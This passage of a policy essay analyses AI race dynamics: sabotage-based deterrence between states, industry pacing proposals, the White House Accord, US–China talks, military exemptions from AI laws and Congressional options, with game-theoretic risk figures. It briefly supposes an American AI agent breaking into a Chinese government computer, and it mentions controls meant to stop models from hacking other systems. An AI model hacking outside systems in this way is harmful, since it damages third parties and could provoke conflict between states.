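Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state that comes close to dominance through AI. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and if those failed, they might bomb data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to race. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it safer, they want states to build data centres away from cities, allow more inspection and explain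 in advance how they would escalate.

In one of the RAND examples, a country that accelerates alone gains 16 and adds a danger valued at 10, so both countries race. Even a 40% chance that sabotage would wipe out the extra prize for coming first would reduce the gain to 9.6, less than the danger, and make mutual restraint stable.

But the threat of sabotage does have to be credible, and the attacker needs to know when to act. A breakthrough inside a data centre is harder to detect than a nuclear attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals may misread how close a project is. If they miss a real breakthrough, deterrence fails, and if they mistake an ordinary training run for one, they might start a war needlessly. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also questioned in 2025 whether sabotage would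 be as easy and as stabilising as the strategy assumes.

The threat of sabotage would reach private developers as well as military programmes, since a bomb or a computer virus can be used against either. A company can't retaliate against a foreign state, so it would look to its own government for protection. The company might also spread its machines over many sites or move them underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors want openness, but states that fear sabotage have a strong reason to hide what they are doing. Their militaries would probably also become more involved in private AI development.

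### What the letter and Amodei's proposals led to

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build, with other countries, the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The count later reached 1,171, and the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

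They wanted the ability to slow down, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. By early December the US government had apparently announced no programme to build such mechanisms, although its talks with China cover a few of the same problems.

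Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. According to ANI's September 2026 report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, he wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

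Evaluators inside a company would see models long before the public did, so they could reduce secrecy even if they had no power to stop anything. It is unclear how far either company has got with them. Coordinating the pace would resemble Gan's common rule, but by December the industry had no binding agreement on it. Neither promise covers military programmes, and an evaluator without a security clearance couldn't even examine a company's own model once it was on a classified network.

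### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia on 29 September. The one-page accord commits each company to technical controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the results. The controls are meant to prevent models from hacking into other systems, among other things, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

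The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and Baker Botts notes that it doesn't appear to apply to the rest of the industry. It also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the companies would race just as hard. Audits might still lead them to devote more computing power to safety. If every company raised that share from 5% to 25%, the model's chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The gain is limited because the companies would respond by moving all their remaining computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers. Adding a common limit on speed would reduce the risk to 4%.

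On 3 December officials met the companies, with SpaceX now attending for xAI, and the White House announced a timetable for the Accord (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The Super Intelligence Force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI should appear at about the same time.

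These are useful steps if the auditors are independent and the companies act on the findings. But the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits, so outsiders may have trouble telling whether it has changed anything. It also sets no rules for how the armed forces test or use the models they buy.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a September speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries aimed to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China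 Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent expected to advance the talks at the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Xi said the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

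This is the only one of the four initiatives that applies directly to the armed forces. It is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to glancing at a screen. The agreement, as Bessent described it, concerns the use of AI and would not stop either country from building more powerful systems as fast as it can.

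The incident channel could do more to reduce the risk of panic. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government computer, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. The Medicare case shows how slow such a warning can be, even between allies. It isn't clear whether the channel is working yet, or whether the dialogue has held a formal session.

The two countries are still competing hard, even if both sincerely want to avoid an accident. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been using through foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) treats the new rules as a test of the improved relationship.

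### When a rule leaves the armed forces out

Laws on AI often exempt the military. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers any type of organisation, including private contractors. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence. The exemptions exist partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and partly because armed forces have secrets they can't show to an ordinary regulator.

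The AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and an army still has to follow the Act's rules for the hospitals, and a military system comes under the Act if somebody later puts it to civilian use. But a model built only for a defence ministry could stay outside the law from training to retirement. If the civilian rules were strict enough, a developer might prefer to do its riskiest work under a military contract.

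The basic race model shows what an exemption might do. Suppose a company and a military programme have equal abilities and maximum enmity, with µ at 1, and a law forces the company to take every precaution. If the military programme chooses a safety level of s, it wins with probability 1 − s²/2. Its expected payoff is therefore

s(1 − s²/2),

which is highest when s is about 0.82. The military programme then wins two thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 12%. Without any law it would be 50%.

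A rule that binds only one side can still prevent most of the danger. The military programme takes more care than before because it is now more likely to win, and so to suffer from its own recklessness. However, power usually goes to the competitor that the rule doesn't cover. The military programme would also have a reason to lobby for its exemption, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54, from 0.5 under a rule that binds both.

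Gan's figures support this. If two of the three competitors obeyed the 0.06% limit and a military programme kept its share at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40%. A rough calculation suggests that the military programme would do better to cut its share to about 4%, because it would still be almost certain to win, and the risk would then fall below 20%. If two competitors didn't obey the limit, they would keep racing each other, and the risk would be 57%.

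Exempting a single military programme may therefore be acceptably safe if its commanders share these worries and know they are well ahead. The exemption is much more dangerous if a rival state exempts its armed forces too, because the two programmes would then race each other whatever the companies did. Most of the pressure for military exemptions comes from fear of such a rival.

Congress could write rules for both private AI projects and military programmes, and the November 2026 elections made it more willing to try. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who favours regulation, reports that the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in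 the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, such as requiring developers to protect their weights from Chinese spies and report incidents to Congress. He also suggests adding AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. The annual defence bill is an obvious place for testing requirements, because it already sets policy for the Pentagon and its contractors. Congress could also override a veto, as it did nine days after Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020.
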